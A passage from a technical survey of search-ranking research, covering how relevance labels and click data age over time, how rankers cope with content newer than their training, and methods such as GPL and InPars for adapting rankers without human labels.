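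This comparison probably misses the worst labels, because a page that is no longer related to the query is unlikely to enter the judging pool.

Carrying the labels over also created a problem unrelated to false labels. Only pages from the old collection could have a label, and they made up less than a quarter of the new collection. If a training program drew its negatives from the whole new collection, every positive was an old page and most negatives were probably new ones. A ranker could then reduce its loss by learning to recognise pages from the old collection. It couldn't have recognised them by outdated text, because the organisers had downloaded all the pages again.

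Some rankers seem to have learned to favor pages from the old collection. In a random ranking, 22.5% of the top ten pages would be old. A good ranker should exceed that, because Bing had found those pages for MS MARCO queries, but in some submissions the share was about 72%. These submissions were among the best by the MS MARCO labels but not by NIST's. When Craswell and colleagues removed the new pages from the results and from NIST's labels, Kendall's τ between the system rankings produced by the two sets of labels rose from 0.43 to 0.56. They recommend drawing the negatives from old pages too, so that a page's origin no longer helps a ranker tell positives from negatives.

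Two pairs of passage submissions fit this explanation. Judging by their names, one ranker in each pair was trained on MS MARCO v1 and the other on v2 or both versions.

| Submission | Reciprocal rank, MS MARCO labels | nDCG@10, NIST labels |
|---|---|---|
| NLE_P_v1 | 0.208 | 0.735 |
| NLE_P_V1andV2 | 0.234 | 0.672 |
| ielab-robertav1 | 0.185 | 0.655 |
| ielab-robertav2 | 0.223 | 0.623 |

If this reading of the names is right, training on the transferred labels raised scores on the MS MARCO labels and lowered them on NIST's. A preference for old pages would have that effect, but noisier passage labels could also explain the lower NIST scores.

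The following year, the organisers kept the old labels for training and development but not for testing. *Overview of the TREC 2022 Deep Learning Track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with 76 queries that had not been used to build the collection, all with new judgments from NIST. The best ranker based on a pretrained language model scored 125% higher than the best traditional one. Harder queries may have widened the gap, but the old labels were evidently still good enough to train on, since many of the language-model rankers had presumably learned from them.

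### Web search from month to month

LongEval, an annual competition, measures how the performance of search systems changes over time. Its web data are monthly snapshots from the French search engine Qwant. The organisers use a statistical model to estimate relevance from users' clicks. Participants receive labels only for the earlier months, and the organisers test their systems on later ones.

The first two editions gave very different results. In 2023, the training data came from June 2022 and the tests from June, July and September. *Extended Overview of the CLEF-2023 LongEval Lab* (Alkhalifa, Bilal and colleagues, 2023) reports average nDCG scores of 0.320, 0.326 and 0.323, with no sign of a decline. In the 2024 edition, with training data from January 2023, the average fell from 0.318 in June to 0.238 in August (Alkhalifa, Borkakoty and colleagues, 2024, *Extended overview of the CLEF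 2024 LongEval Lab*). All but one of the systems lost between 22% and 32%, whether or not they used a neural network. Such similar losses across different systems suggest that the August test was simply harder.

The 2025 edition of LongEval had far more data, with 119,341 training queries from June 2022 to February 2023 and 63,416 test queries from March to August 2023 (Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues, 2025, *LongEval at CLEF 2025*). The newest clicks a system could use were therefore about a month old in the March test and six months old in the August test.

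To separate a system's own decline from changes in the test, the organisers used the effect ratio, which Keller, Breuer and Schaer (2024) adapted for this purpose in *Replicability Measures for Longitudinal Information Retrieval Evaluation*. It compares a system's lead over BM25 at two dates:

effect ratio = (system − BM25 at the later date) / (system − BM25 at the earlier date)

The table gives nDCG@10 and the organisers' effect ratios, with March as the earlier date. An effect ratio of 1 means the system has kept its whole lead, and 0.5 means it has kept half.

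| System | March | May | August | Effect ratio, May | Effect ratio, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.254 | | |
| Boosting of formerly clicked pages | 0.529 | 0.498 | 0.374 | 0.828 | 0.484 |
| rr-ps | 0.402 | 0.410 | 0.337 | 0.970 | 0.683 |
| RISE | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.381 | 0.939 | 0.626 |

The boosting system raises a page's score if people clicked on it for the same query in the past. Its lead over BM25 fell from 0.247 in March (0.529 against 0.282) to 0.120 in August (0.374 against 0.254). After five months, it had kept about 48% of its lead. These scores give 48.6%, but the official value is slightly lower because it leaves out queries for which BM25 found nothing.

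The other two systems kept more of their lead: in August, rr-ps still had 68% and RISE had 63%. The rr-ps system ranked pages higher when the query words were close together, and it re-ranked the results with sentence vectors. RISE gave extra weight to titles and web addresses and used a language model to expand the queries. The organisers do not mention either team using old clicks.

Other entries suggest the same pattern. Six more systems that boosted previously clicked pages kept between 35% and 43% of their leads. One of the teams that used labels from earlier months had the best March score, 0.546, but fell to 0.368 in August, behind RISE and the simple boosting system.

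Old clicks were still worth using in August, when the boosting system led BM25 by 0.120 and rr-ps led it by 0.083. A search engine with six-month-old clicks would do better to keep using them than to discard them, at least if it had to choose between these two systems.

### Why the old clicks lost value

The halved lead doesn't mean that half the labels had become false. BM25 uses no labels, and its score also fell by about 10% between March and August, so part of every system's decline must come from the test. Subtracting BM25's score doesn't completely remove the test's contribution. If a harder test lowers all scores by 10%, it also lowers the difference between any two of them by 10%, so a system whose labels had not aged would have an effect ratio of 0.9.

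Dividing each system's lead over BM25 by BM25's own score avoids this problem. The boosting system scored 88% higher than BM25 in March and 47% higher in August, while rr-ps's lead fell from 43% to 33%. The boosting system kept a little over half its relative lead and rr-ps kept about three quarters, so the harder test doesn't fully explain why the boosting system lost more.

Much of the gap could come from queries that stopped recurring. The boosting system can only help with queries that people have typed before. Suppose it adds 0.5 to the score of each such query. If the share of queries with a history falls from half in March to a quarter in August, the average gain falls from 0.25 to 0.125, even though every old label is still correct. The LongEval data from 2022 show that recurrence can fall quickly, since 31% of the June training queries reappeared in the July test and 24% in the September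 test.

Cancellieri and colleagues don't say how many of the test queries in March and August had a history. In the previous edition, the share of test queries that also occurred in training fell from 32% in June to 17% in August. But the August set was almost four times as large and contained a larger number of the January queries. So a change in the size of the test set can look like a change in what people search for.

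Two teams each tried to address one cause. One grouped similar queries so that a new query could benefit from the clicks on an old one with different spelling or word order. Its better version kept 43% of its lead, less than plain boosting did. The other compared the old and new text of a page before boosting it, which should help if changed pages are the problem, but its three versions kept only 35–37%. Perhaps the groups and comparisons were poor, or each method addressed only a small part of the loss. A better test would run one system on the same August queries with clicks of different ages, and report results for recurring queries separately.

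The effect ratio can also be misleading for systems that start close to BM25. One entry was almost level with BM25 in March and scored 0.216 against BM25's 0.254 in August, yet its official ratio is 24.2 because the March difference, which is the divisor, was near zero. Small test sets make this worse. Keller and colleagues followed several rankers on 124 queries that occurred in June, July and September 2022. From June to September, monoT5 seemingly lost most of its lead by nDCG (an effect ratio of 0.19) but increased it by the share of relevant pages in the top ten (1.16).

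How stable a system appears also depends on what it is compared with. Cancellieri and colleagues describe the boosting system as notably stable when they score each system relative to all the other participants. This is consistent with the halved lead over BM25, because many of the other systems also declined, some for the same reason.

No team in 2025 trained or fine-tuned a ranker on the earlier snapshots. Teams used the old clicks directly, to boost pages, expand queries or build other signals. A ranker trained on the same clicks would also learn general patterns, such as which kinds of page answer which kinds of question, and these patterns probably stay useful longer than a record of clicks on particular pages. The 48% is therefore best read as a result about using old clicks directly, and a trained ranker may well go out of date more slowly.

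The changes matter less to someone who only needs to choose a system. Kendall's τ between the March and August rankings was 0.89, so about 95% of system pairs stayed in the same order.

### Scientific search

Scientific papers change less than web pages, and a paper's findings can stay relevant for decades. LongEval added a science task in 2025, with queries and clicks from CORE, a search engine for open-access research. The training data came from November and December 2024. The organisers tested the systems on 99 other queries from the same period and on 492 from January 2025.

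Of the 20 submissions with usable results for both periods, 19 scored higher in January. One BM25 system rose from 0.102 to 0.292 although it used no training labels, so more accurate labels can't explain its improvement. The two sets of queries evidently differed in difficulty, and the size of the rise is uncertain because the first set had only 99 queries.

According to CLEF, the European evaluation forum that hosts LongEval, the 2026 edition focuses on scholarly search. Scores fell this time. *Submitted and Diagnostic Analysis of Full-Text Temporal Retrieval for LongEval-Sci* (Wu and Yang, 2026) gives the official nDCG@10 scores for three periods of 2025.

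| System | March–May | June–August | September–November |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, titles and abstracts | 0.270 | 0.236 | 0.140 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B, titles and abstracts | 0.228 | 0.189 | 0.125 |
| BM25, full text | 0.275 | 0.239 | 0.153 |
| BM25, full text and publication dates | 0.285 | 0.267 | 0.180 |

BM25 lost 48% of its score and the dense retriever lost 45%. Stale labels can't explain BM25's loss. The dense retriever also trailed BM25 by less at the end (0.015) than at the start (0.042), so there is no sign that the dense retriever's training had become outdated over these months.

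Publication dates helped more as time passed. The system that used them led ordinary BM25 by 0.015 in spring and by 0.040 in autumn. But when Wu and Yang tried a simple version of this on the spring training queries, full-text BM25's score fell from 0.330 to 0.009. They suspect that the date scores had too much weight and pushed recent but barely relevant papers to the top. For all 100 of those queries, the newest paper known to be relevant had appeared before March 2025, so ranking that spring's papers higher could only hurt the results.

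## Can a ranker handle content newer than its training?

A ranker's collection can fill with documents about people, products and events that did not exist when its training ended, even if all its old labels are still correct. In early 2020, for example, people began to search for "covid", a word almost nobody had used before. From a test on 2025 news, Abdallah and colleagues infer that new content lowers re-rankers' scores by 5–15%. Comparisons that control for more conditions have found smaller losses or none, though few of them test new names directly.

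### How an encoder reads an unknown name

BERT's vocabulary lacks "covid", so BERT splits the name into "co" and "vid", much as it splits a misspelled word. Each piece starts with a vector learned from other words, which has nothing to do with disease. BERT's layers then adjust each vector to fit the words around it. In "covid symptoms in children", "symptoms" suggests an illness, so the resulting vector may resemble the one for "measles symptoms in children". The context shows what kind of thing "covid" is but provides few facts about it. For instance, an encoder from 2018 can't connect "covid" with a passage about "the virus first reported in Wuhan" unless other words in the query help.

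A dense retriever can confuse two new names that occur in similar contexts. If two drugs came out after it was trained, it may give passages about their side effects almost the same vector, and a query about one drug may return passages about the other. Cross-encoders and late-interaction models should have less trouble because they can match the pieces of a name directly.

BM25 needs no prior information about a name because it counts words in the current collection. A new name gets the high weight of a rare word as soon as documents containing it are indexed.

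Exact matching fails when the query and the document use different names for the same thing, such as "covid" and "novel coronavirus". It also helps less when a new name is an existing word. For example, Meta launched the social network Threads in 2023, but BM25 also matches its name to pages about sewing.

The TREC-COVID results suggest that a new name alone does not make a learned ranker fail. ANCE and ColBERT, both built on language models from before the pandemic, beat BM25 there after Thakur and colleagues filled in the missing labels. But most papers in that collection are about coronaviruses, so the disease's name does little to distinguish relevant papers from irrelevant ones.

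### A test on 2025 news

Abdallah and colleagues built FutureQueryEval to test re-rankers on material from after April 2025. It has 148 queries on subjects such as politics, technology and sport. One is about what Egypt did for injured Palestinians, as highlighted when presidents El-Sisi and Macron visited a hospital in Al-Arish. The researchers collected about 20 documents per query with a general search engine and graded them by hand. They tried some of the queries on GPT-4 to confirm that it lacked the information.

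Older re-rankers still improved the results considerably. MonoT5 dates from 2020 and RankZephyr from 2023, so neither learned from text about these events. Yet the 3-billion-parameter MonoT5 raised BM25's nDCG@10 from 0.464 to 0.608, and RankZephyr raised it to 0.627. RankLLaMA, with 13 billion parameters, reached 0.619. (The paper's text gives 0.590, which is RankLLaMA's nDCG@5.)

The estimated loss of 5–15% comes from comparing scores on FutureQueryEval with scores on older test sets. The table shows nDCG@10, and the BEIR scores are unweighted averages over the eight datasets. BM25's scores on the older sets come from Penha and colleagues and from the *RankSteer* study, so BM25's settings may differ between columns.

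| Ranker | TREC 2019 | Eight BEIR datasets | FutureQueryEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.480 | 0.436 | 0.464 |
| ColBERT-v2 | 0.690 | 0.469 | 0.542 |
| BERT cross-encoder | 0.705 | 0.472 | 0.570 |
| MonoT5-3B | 0.718 | 0.514 | 0.608 |
| RankZephyr | 0.742 | 0.502 | 0.627 |

RankZephyr scores 16% lower on FutureQueryEval's new queries than on TREC's and 25% higher than on the BEIR datasets, so whether new content seems to hurt or help depends on which older test is used for comparison. This remains true after subtracting BM25's score to allow for difficulty, since RankZephyr leads BM25 by about 26 points on TREC, 16 on FutureQueryEval and 7 on BEIR. The TREC queries use MS MARCO passages, which match the training data, so we would expect a large lead there regardless of the content's date.

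FutureQueryEval also differs from the older tests in ways unrelated to time. Its collection contains only the 2,787 documents that the search engine returned for these queries, so most of the competing documents are about other events and easy to reject. MS MARCO has 8.8 million passages, many of them on closely related topics.

The paper also compares types of re-ranker. Listwise methods lost an average of 8%, pointwise methods 12% and pairwise methods 15%. But some individual scores seem to result from faults in the set-up. ListT5-3B, a listwise model, scored 0.097, while a random shuffle of BM25's 100 candidates would score about 0.09 with six or seven relevant documents per query. InRanker, a smaller model trained to imitate MonoT5, scored between 0.31 and 0.34 in its three sizes, well below BM25. It had also done worse than BM25 on Natural Questions, whose questions are years old, so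 new content can't fully explain its low scores.

To isolate the effect of time, a test would need old and new queries of the same kind, over similar collections, with labels from the same process. Comparing rankers whose training ended before the events with rankers whose training ended after them would also help.

### Old questions over new documents

Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026), in *Still Fresh?*, kept the questions the same and changed only the documents, whereas both changed in LongEval. The 203 questions came from FreshStack, a benchmark for technical search. Programmers had asked them on Stack Overflow in 2023 and 2024 about LangChain, a software library for building applications on language models. GPT-4o had divided the answers into 640 short facts. The researchers took the documents from ten related code repositories as they stood in October 2024 and October 2025.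 Another language model, Cohere's Command A, decided which documents supported which facts at each date.

Over that year, LangChain's repository shrank by two thirds, from 11,037 documents to 3,628. The whole collection shrank much less, from 43,558 documents to 39,165, and still held at least one supporting document for 639 of the 640 facts. LangChain's share of the supporting documents fell from 50.9% in 2024 to 24.8% in 2025. For one question about an import error, the number of relevant documents rose from 12 to 26, and the largest share now came from LlamaIndex, a competing library.

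The table gives a version of nDCG@10 that reduces the credit for facts that higher-ranked documents already cover.

| Ranker | October 2024 | October 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.228 | 0.187 | −18% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.503 | 0.480 | −5% |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 0.464 | 0.434 | −6% |
| GTE-large v1.5 | 0.324 | 0.276 | −15% |
| Jina v4 | 0.408 | 0.417 | +2% |

BM25 has no training to go out of date, but it lost the largest share of its score. Of the 13 embedding models in the study, only GTE-large fell by more points. The new collection is evidently harder to search by matching words, perhaps because other libraries use different names for the same functions. Qwen3-Embedding-8B kept its whole lead over BM25, which was 0.275 in 2024 and 0.293 in 2025, an effect ratio of 1.07.

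The order of the 14 rankers also stayed similar, though how similar depended on the measure. Kendall's τ between the two dates was 0.98 for recall in the first 50 results, 0.85 for the measure in the table and 0.69 for the share of facts that the first 20 results cover. Of the 91 pairs of rankers, about one changed order on the first measure, seven on the second and 14 on the third.

This is good evidence that a large reorganisation of documents need not harm a learned ranker. It is weaker evidence about new names, because every question predates the change. The facts also come from the old answers, so a document that describes only a newer solution earns no credit, even if LangChain's developers now recommend it. Some of the models are recent enough that they may have been trained on documents from the 2025 collection. The ten repositories also overlap, so the facts were still available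 after LangChain removed its own pages. A company that deletes its only manual for a product has no other source for those facts.

### Before and after a knowledge cutoff

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. *ScholarCatalyst* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a knowledge cutoff to divide a test in two. In its benchmark, a system must find earlier papers whose ideas could help with a research question. Each question describes a real project as it stood at the start, and the finished paper's lead authors judged which earlier papers did help or could have helped. The system searches only papers published before the project's own.

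For the cutoff analysis, Kim and colleagues selected 23 projects published between February and December 2025 and 23 published between May and August 2026, matched as closely as possible by subject. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has a training cutoff of February 2026, so its training data may include the finished papers from the earlier group, including their reference lists, but not those from the later group. The model worked as an agent that searched with the dense retriever Gemini Embedding 2 and then scored each paper it found from 0 to 10.

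The earlier projects were harder. The retriever alone found 49% of their relevant papers in its first 100 results, compared with 63% for the later projects. Because this difference would have made systems look better on newer work, Kim and colleagues compared the agent with the retriever within each group. The agent's recall in the first 20 results was 0.07 higher than the retriever's for the earlier projects and 0.06 higher for the later ones, so there was no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol benefited from papers it might have learned from.

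Another agent, built on Gemini 3.7 Flash, gained 0.11 in both groups when Kim and colleagues gave it the finished paper's title and abstract. If GPT-5.6 Sol had memorized the earlier papers well enough to benefit similarly, its lead should have been larger on those papers.

The test is too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Each group has 23 main questions with about three relevant papers each, so finding one more paper raises the average recall by about 0.014, which is more than the difference between the two leads. Most of the collection dates from 2020 to 2024, so the documents to be found are old in both groups. The analysis therefore tests whether a model benefits from having the answers in its training data. It does not measure how well a model judges documents newer than its cutoff.

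### Evidence from text classifiers

Studies of classifiers have tracked decay over longer periods, though classifiers assign labels and don't rank documents for a query. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained classifiers on all the data up to a given date and tested them on later periods. One task was to assign scientific papers from 2000 to 2025 to seven subjects, such as computer vision or quantum physics. The table shows the results for small Transformers, the same type of network as BERT. The scores are AUC as a percentage, averaged over the subjects.

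| Training data up to | Average AUC in later years | Loss compared with the last training year |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 93.5 | 2.9 points |
| 2008 | 95.4 | 3.0 points |
| 2016 | 96.5 | 2.2 points |
| 2024 | 96.3 | 0.2 points |

The first row covers 25 later years and the last covers only one, 2025, so the rows don't show that newer classifiers age more slowly. The early rows also understate the problem of new words. All these networks process text with RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that was trained on text written long after 2000 or 2008. Only in the last row is the later text newer than the training data of both the classifier and RoBERTa.

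The other text task was to predict the star rating of an Amazon review from its wording. The measure was squared error, with each of the five ratings counting equally. A recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, had an error of 0.680 on reviews from the end of its training period and 0.797 on later ones. DeBERTa-v3, a pretrained model with fixed weights and a small output layer trained for the task, went from 0.806 to 0.849. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that models that fit their training period most closely tend to decay fastest. But on average the recurrent network was still more accurate on the later reviews, so a slow decline alone is not enough reason to prefer a model.

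Search may well be more sensitive to new names than these tasks are. A classifier can recognise a physics paper from its general vocabulary even if the particle in the title is new, but someone searching for that particle wants papers about it, not about another particle.

### Adding names without retraining

One remedy is to store information about names outside the network, where it is easy to update. Yamada, Ri and colleagues did this with KPR, an extension of DPR, in *Dynamic Injection of Entity Knowledge into Dense Retrievers* (2025). KPR has a separate vector for each of 7.2 million entities (particular people, places or things) in Wikipedia.

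To make an entity's vector, the researchers take up to 128 Wikipedia passages that link to the entity and replace its name in each with a mask, a placeholder for a hidden word. BERT produces a vector for each masked position, and the entity's vector is the average of these. It therefore reflects the contexts in which the entity occurs, not the spelling of its name.

A dictionary built from Wikipedia's links lists the names that can refer to each entity. When a query or passage contains one of these names, KPR looks up the matching vectors. If the name is ambiguous, like "Apple", KPR uses all the likely candidates. A small extra layer weights each entity's vector by how well the entity fits the rest of the text and adds the result to the text's vector. The entity vectors stay fixed while this layer is trained, so people can later add a new entity by computing its vector and entering its names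 in the dictionary.

The table shows the percentage of questions for which the first 20 passages contained the answer. EntityQuestions is the set of simple questions, many about rare names, on which DPR had done worse than BM25.

| Ranker | EntityQuestions | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 71.2 | 59.1 |
| DPR | 56.8 | 79.3 |
| KPR with random entity vectors | 64.9 | 80.3 |
| KPR | 69.4 | 80.7 |
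| BGE-base | 71.0 | 82.3 |
| KPR built on BGE-base | 76.8 | 82.4 |

KPR removed most of DPR's deficit on EntityQuestions. It did about as well as BM25 on the rarest names and much better on common ones. With a stronger retriever, BGE-base, it beat BM25 overall.

In the row with random vectors, KPR keeps roughly two thirds of its improvement over DPR. A random vector carries no information about an entity, but if it stays fixed, it adds the same signal to the query and the right passage. KPR's main benefit may therefore be a form of exact matching inside a dense retriever, with the added advantage that two names for the same entity can share a vector.

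Yamada and colleagues tested rare names, not names that appeared after training. The two cases are similar, since many of the rare names presumably never occurred in KPR's training questions. But BERT's pretraining data included Wikipedia, which probably contained many of them. A direct test would add entities from after BERT's release and use questions about them.

Updating KPR also takes work. Anyone who adds an entity has to re-encode the stored passages that mention it, because their vectors don't yet include it. The method needs texts that link names to entities, which Wikipedia provides but a company's internal documents may not. New meanings of old words can be slow to enter the dictionary, because it leaves out any meaning that accounts for less than 30% of a name's links. For example, it would leave out the social network Threads until at least 30% of the Wikipedia links under that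 name pointed to it.

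## Can a ranker be adapted without new human labels?

A company that wants to use a learned ranker on its own documents usually has plenty of text but no relevance labels. It can adapt the ranker by having a language model write queries for the documents, and sometimes labels too. It can also train on the documents alone, give some of the original training queries more weight, or combine the ranker with BM25. With the small rankers of 2021, the best of these methods added several points of nDCG@10. Large models gain less, except where the criteria for relevance differ from those in the original training data.

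### An early mixed result

A synthetic query is one that a model writes for a given document, and that document is then treated as relevant to the query. Thakur and colleagues tested this in BEIR as GenQ. They trained T5, a general text-to-text model, on MS MARCO to turn a passage into a question, then used it to write five queries for each of up to 100,000 documents per dataset. For each dataset, they further trained a separate copy of TAS-B on the resulting query-document pairs, using the other documents in each batch as negatives.

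GenQ raised the score on TREC-COVID from 0.481 to 0.619 but lowered it on Natural Questions from 0.463 to 0.358. Across BEIR's 18 targets, it beat TAS-B on eight, tied on one and lost on nine. Most of the gains were on specialised text, such as biomedical papers and technical forums. The largest losses, apart from one on news articles, were on datasets that use Wikipedia.

TAS-B already performed well on questions about Wikipedia, and it had learned fine distinctions from the scores of a cross-encoder and ColBERT. GenQ trained it only to distinguish a query's passage from random others. Training on this easier task probably overwrote some of what it had learned.

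### GPL: learning from score margins

Wang, Thakur and colleagues (2021), in *GPL*, kept the synthetic queries but replaced the yes-or-no labels. GPL stands for generative pseudo labeling. It needs only unlabelled passages from the target, because all the models it relies on learned from MS MARCO. The procedure has four steps:

1. A T5 model writes at least three queries per passage, or about 250,000 in total. If the collection is large, it uses a sample of the passages.
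2. For each query, two existing dense retrievers each fetch 50 similar passages as negatives.
3. A cross-encoder scores the query with its source passage and with one of the negatives. The difference between the two scores is the margin.
4. The dense retriever learns to reproduce that margin with its own scores. The loss is the squared difference between the two margins.

One synthetic query for FiQA, BEIR's set of financial questions, was "what is futures contract". The cross-encoder gave the source passage 10.3. It gave 2.0 to a passage that mentions a futures contract without explaining it, and 8.2 to another passage that does define the term. The margins are therefore 8.3 and 2.1. Suppose the dense retriever scores the source passage at 9 and both of the others at 5. Its own margin is 4 each time, so the losses are

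(4 − 8.3)² = 18.5 and (4 − 2.1)² = 3.6.

Training will push the first negative further below the source passage and bring the second closer to it. A contrastive loss would push both down equally, even though the second answers the query.

Margins also limit the damage from bad queries. If a query has nothing to do with its source passage, the cross-encoder gives that passage a low score, so the retriever doesn't learn to match the two. Wang and colleagues made the query writer increasingly random until it produced text such as "how soon to transfer coffee bean fses to healthcare". GPL still beat the unadapted retriever by about 3 points on FiQA, whereas contrastive training on such queries made the retriever worse. Much of GPL's benefit must therefore come from the cross-encoder's scores for target passages.

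The table gives average nDCG@10. The six specialised datasets cover finance, science, medicine, technical forums and news.

| Ranker | Six specialised datasets | All 18 BEIR targets |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.485 | 0.429 |
| Dense retriever trained on MS MARCO | 0.452 | 0.400 |
| Synthetic queries, contrastive loss | 0.488 | 0.404 |
| GPL | 0.515 | 0.445 |
| Pretraining on target text, then GPL | 0.529 | 0.453 |
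| BM25 and cross-encoder | 0.547 | 0.482 |

On Natural Questions, contrastive training on the synthetic queries lowered TAS-B's score from 0.463 to 0.363, while using GPL instead raised it to 0.483. Both methods used the same queries, so the queries were good enough to learn from once they had better labels.

GPL doesn't always beat BM25. On a version of BioASQ cut down to a million passages, it scored 0.610 against BM25's 0.707. On Touché, the version built on TAS-B scored 0.255 against BM25's 0.367. The cross-encoder also makes BM25's results worse on Touché, so its scores are poor training targets for a retriever there. GPL also needs a reasonable amount of text. With 1,000 passages from the news collection Robust04, it did worse than no adaptation (0.376 against 0.390). With 10,000 it reached 0.414, and more than 50,000 brought no further gain.

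Adaptation requires a modest amount of computing. Training a retriever of this size for 100,000 steps takes about ten hours on one older data-centre GPU. Scoring with the cross-encoder takes additional time, as does re-encoding the whole collection, which is necessary because training changes every passage vector. The gain nearly disappears if the cross-encoder also re-ranks the results at query time. Re-ranking BM25's results gave 0.547 on the six datasets, and re-ranking those of the best adapted retriever gave 0.551. GPL is therefore most useful where a cross-encoder would be too slow or expensive to run on every search.

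### InPars, Promptagator and DUQGen

GPL's query generator was trained on MS MARCO and tends to produce web-style questions for any collection. Later methods used large language models, which can follow examples given in a prompt. In *InPars*, Bonifacio, Abonizio and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 three passages with matching questions and had it generate a question for a fourth. They did this for 100,000 documents from the target collection and kept the 10,000 questions whose words GPT-3 had assigned the highest probability. For each question, they drew a random negative from BM25's top 1,000 documents. They then used these pairs to fine-tune the re-ranker monoT5, which had already been trained on MS MARCO.

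The 3-billion-parameter monoT5's score rose from 0.795 to 0.847 on TREC-COVID and fell from 0.633 to 0.630 on Natural Questions. Writing the 100,000 questions cost $100 to $300 at 2022 prices.

It is less clear whether the gain depends on having the target's documents. In another test, Bonifacio and colleagues trained monoT5 only on synthetic questions, written for either target documents or MS MARCO passages. Using target documents raised scores by 2 to 3 points on TREC-COVID and Natural Questions, but using MS MARCO passages was 3 points better on Robust04. The two versions also used different prompts, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the documents.

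*InPars-v2* (Jeronymo, Fadaee and colleagues, 2023) replaced GPT-3 with an open model and used monoT5 itself to select the best 10,000 pairs. The average score on BEIR rose from 0.533 to 0.545, but the score fell from 0.309 to 0.291 on Touché, where BM25 scores 0.442, and from 0.379 to 0.369 on ArguAna. Scores probably fell on these two datasets because the filter keeps pairs that an MS MARCO re-ranker already scores as relevant, so training on them can't teach it a different meaning of relevance. In an early trial, a prompt written for ArguAna, where the right result is a counterargument, added more than 10 points.

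*Promptagator* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) centers on that kind of prompt. The researchers gave a language model a short description of each task and two to eight real pairs of queries and relevant documents, so the method needs a few human labels. The model, the 137-billion-parameter FLAN, generated eight queries for each of up to a million documents. The researchers then trained a first retriever on all the generated pairs and dropped every query for which it didn't rank the source document first. This filter doesn't depend on what counts as relevant in MS MARCO.

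On 11 BEIR datasets, Promptagator's retriever averaged 0.478, compared with 0.455 for GPL and 0.418 for BM25. Without the real examples, it averaged 0.455, the same as GPL. The examples helped most on Touché, where they raised the score from 0.266 to 0.345, close to BM25's 0.367.

A few bad examples can also do harm. On Climate-FEVER, a set of claims about the climate, Promptagator scored 0.214 without examples and 0.168 with them. BEIR counts some documents in this dataset as relevant even though the original annotators found that they neither support nor refute the claim. With examples from FEVER, a similar dataset, the score rose to 0.240. The filter raised scores by 2.5 points on average but lowered them on NFCorpus and SciFact, the two datasets with the fewest synthetic queries.

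Dai and colleagues generated 58 million queries, but a much smaller effort may be enough. Gwon, Jedidi and Lin (2025), in *Study on LLMs for Promptagator-Style Dense Retriever Training*, repeated the method with open models and at most 100,000 documents per dataset. Across seven datasets, retrievers trained on queries from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters averaged 0.451, and those trained on queries from a Qwen model with 14 billion averaged 0.448. Only queries from a model with 1 billion parameters gave clearly worse results, averaging 0.396. Generating one full set of queries with the 3-billion-parameter Llama took about nine hours on four GPUs.

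A larger model also graded the synthetic queries for relevance, but higher grades were not associated with better rankers. One possible reason is repetition, since eight good queries about the same fact teach a ranker little more than one does.

*DUQGen* (2024) addresses repetition among the documents. If 1% of a hospital's files concern genetic tests, a random sample of 1,000 files will contain about ten of them. DUQGen instead groups the target's documents into clusters, uses the clusters to choose which documents to write queries for, and also varies the queries. It reports consistent improvements over unadapted rankers from a few thousand synthetic examples.

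Even varied synthetic queries may not replace human labels in a narrow field. *Learning to Select* (2026) describes a small component that identifies which dimensions of a dense retriever's vectors matter for a given query. Training it on synthetic queries gave much of the benefit of human labels on MS MARCO, but very little on SciFact and NFCorpus.

### Pretraining on the target's documents

A ranker can also learn a field's vocabulary before it sees any queries. Wang and colleagues compared six ways of pretraining a model on text from the target field, each followed by the usual training on MS MARCO labels. The best, TSDAE, deletes 60% of a passage's words and encodes the rest as one vector, from which a second network must rebuild the full passage. This forces the encoder to learn which words in the field occur together.

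TSDAE raised the average on the six specialised datasets from 0.452 to 0.492. Predicting hidden words, as in BERT's original pretraining, raised it to 0.467, and three of the other methods lowered it slightly. Running TSDAE on MS MARCO's passages instead of the target's gave 0.444, so the gain comes from the target's text. The MS MARCO labels are still essential. Without them, the TSDAE model scored only 0.143, because rebuilding passages doesn't teach a model which passage answers a question. Each new target therefore requires repeating both the pretraining and the training on MS MARCO.

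COCO-DR (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) pretrains on a task closer to retrieval. It treats two pieces of text from the same target document as a matching pair and pieces of other documents as negatives, then trains on them with a contrastive loss. This assumes that two pieces of the same document are related, which is less true of a long report on many subjects than of a short abstract.

Large models have already been trained on a great deal of public text, so further pretraining on published papers probably adds little. Pretraining on a company's internal documents is more likely to help, because no public model should have been trained on them.

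### Training for the worst group of queries

COCO-DR also changes the training on MS MARCO, to prepare the ranker for queries that are rare there. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, in which a rare type of query hardly counts. Distributionally robust training divides the source queries into groups and minimises the loss of the group that is doing worst:

minimise max over groups g of loss(g)

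A common way to emphasize groups with higher loss is to keep a weight for each group, multiply it by e^(η × loss) after every step, and then rescale the weights to add up to 1. η controls how fast the weights change. With η at 1, two groups that start with equal weights and have losses of 0.5 and 1.5 get new weights of 0.27 and 0.73.

In the hospital example, suppose robust training changes the error rates from 10% to 18% on factual queries and from 40% to 25% on medical ones. The average error on the source rises from 13% to 18.7%. At the hospital, where nine queries in ten are medical, the error is

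0.1 × 18% + 0.9 × 25% = 24.3%,

compared with 37% before. The error can't exceed 25% on any mix of these two groups, provided the error rate within each group stays the same. Importance weighting requires an estimate of the target's mix, but robust training needs nothing from the target.

The guarantee doesn't cover new kinds of query, such as questions about genetic tests when the source data has none. Bad labels can also cause problems, because if most of one group's labels are wrong, its loss stays high and training keeps giving more weight to examples the ranker can't learn anything useful from.

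COCO-DR groups similar MS MARCO queries into clusters, then weights each cluster by its loss and by whether a training step on it would lower the loss on the others. This should give less weight to clusters whose loss is high only because their labels are noisy. Yu, Xiong and colleagues report that their 110-million-parameter model beat dense retrievers about 60 times its size on BEIR's average. That result reflects both the pretraining and the reweighting. The newest embedding models are trained on broader data, in which fewer kinds of query are rare, so reweighting may have less to correct.

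### Combining a ranker with BM25

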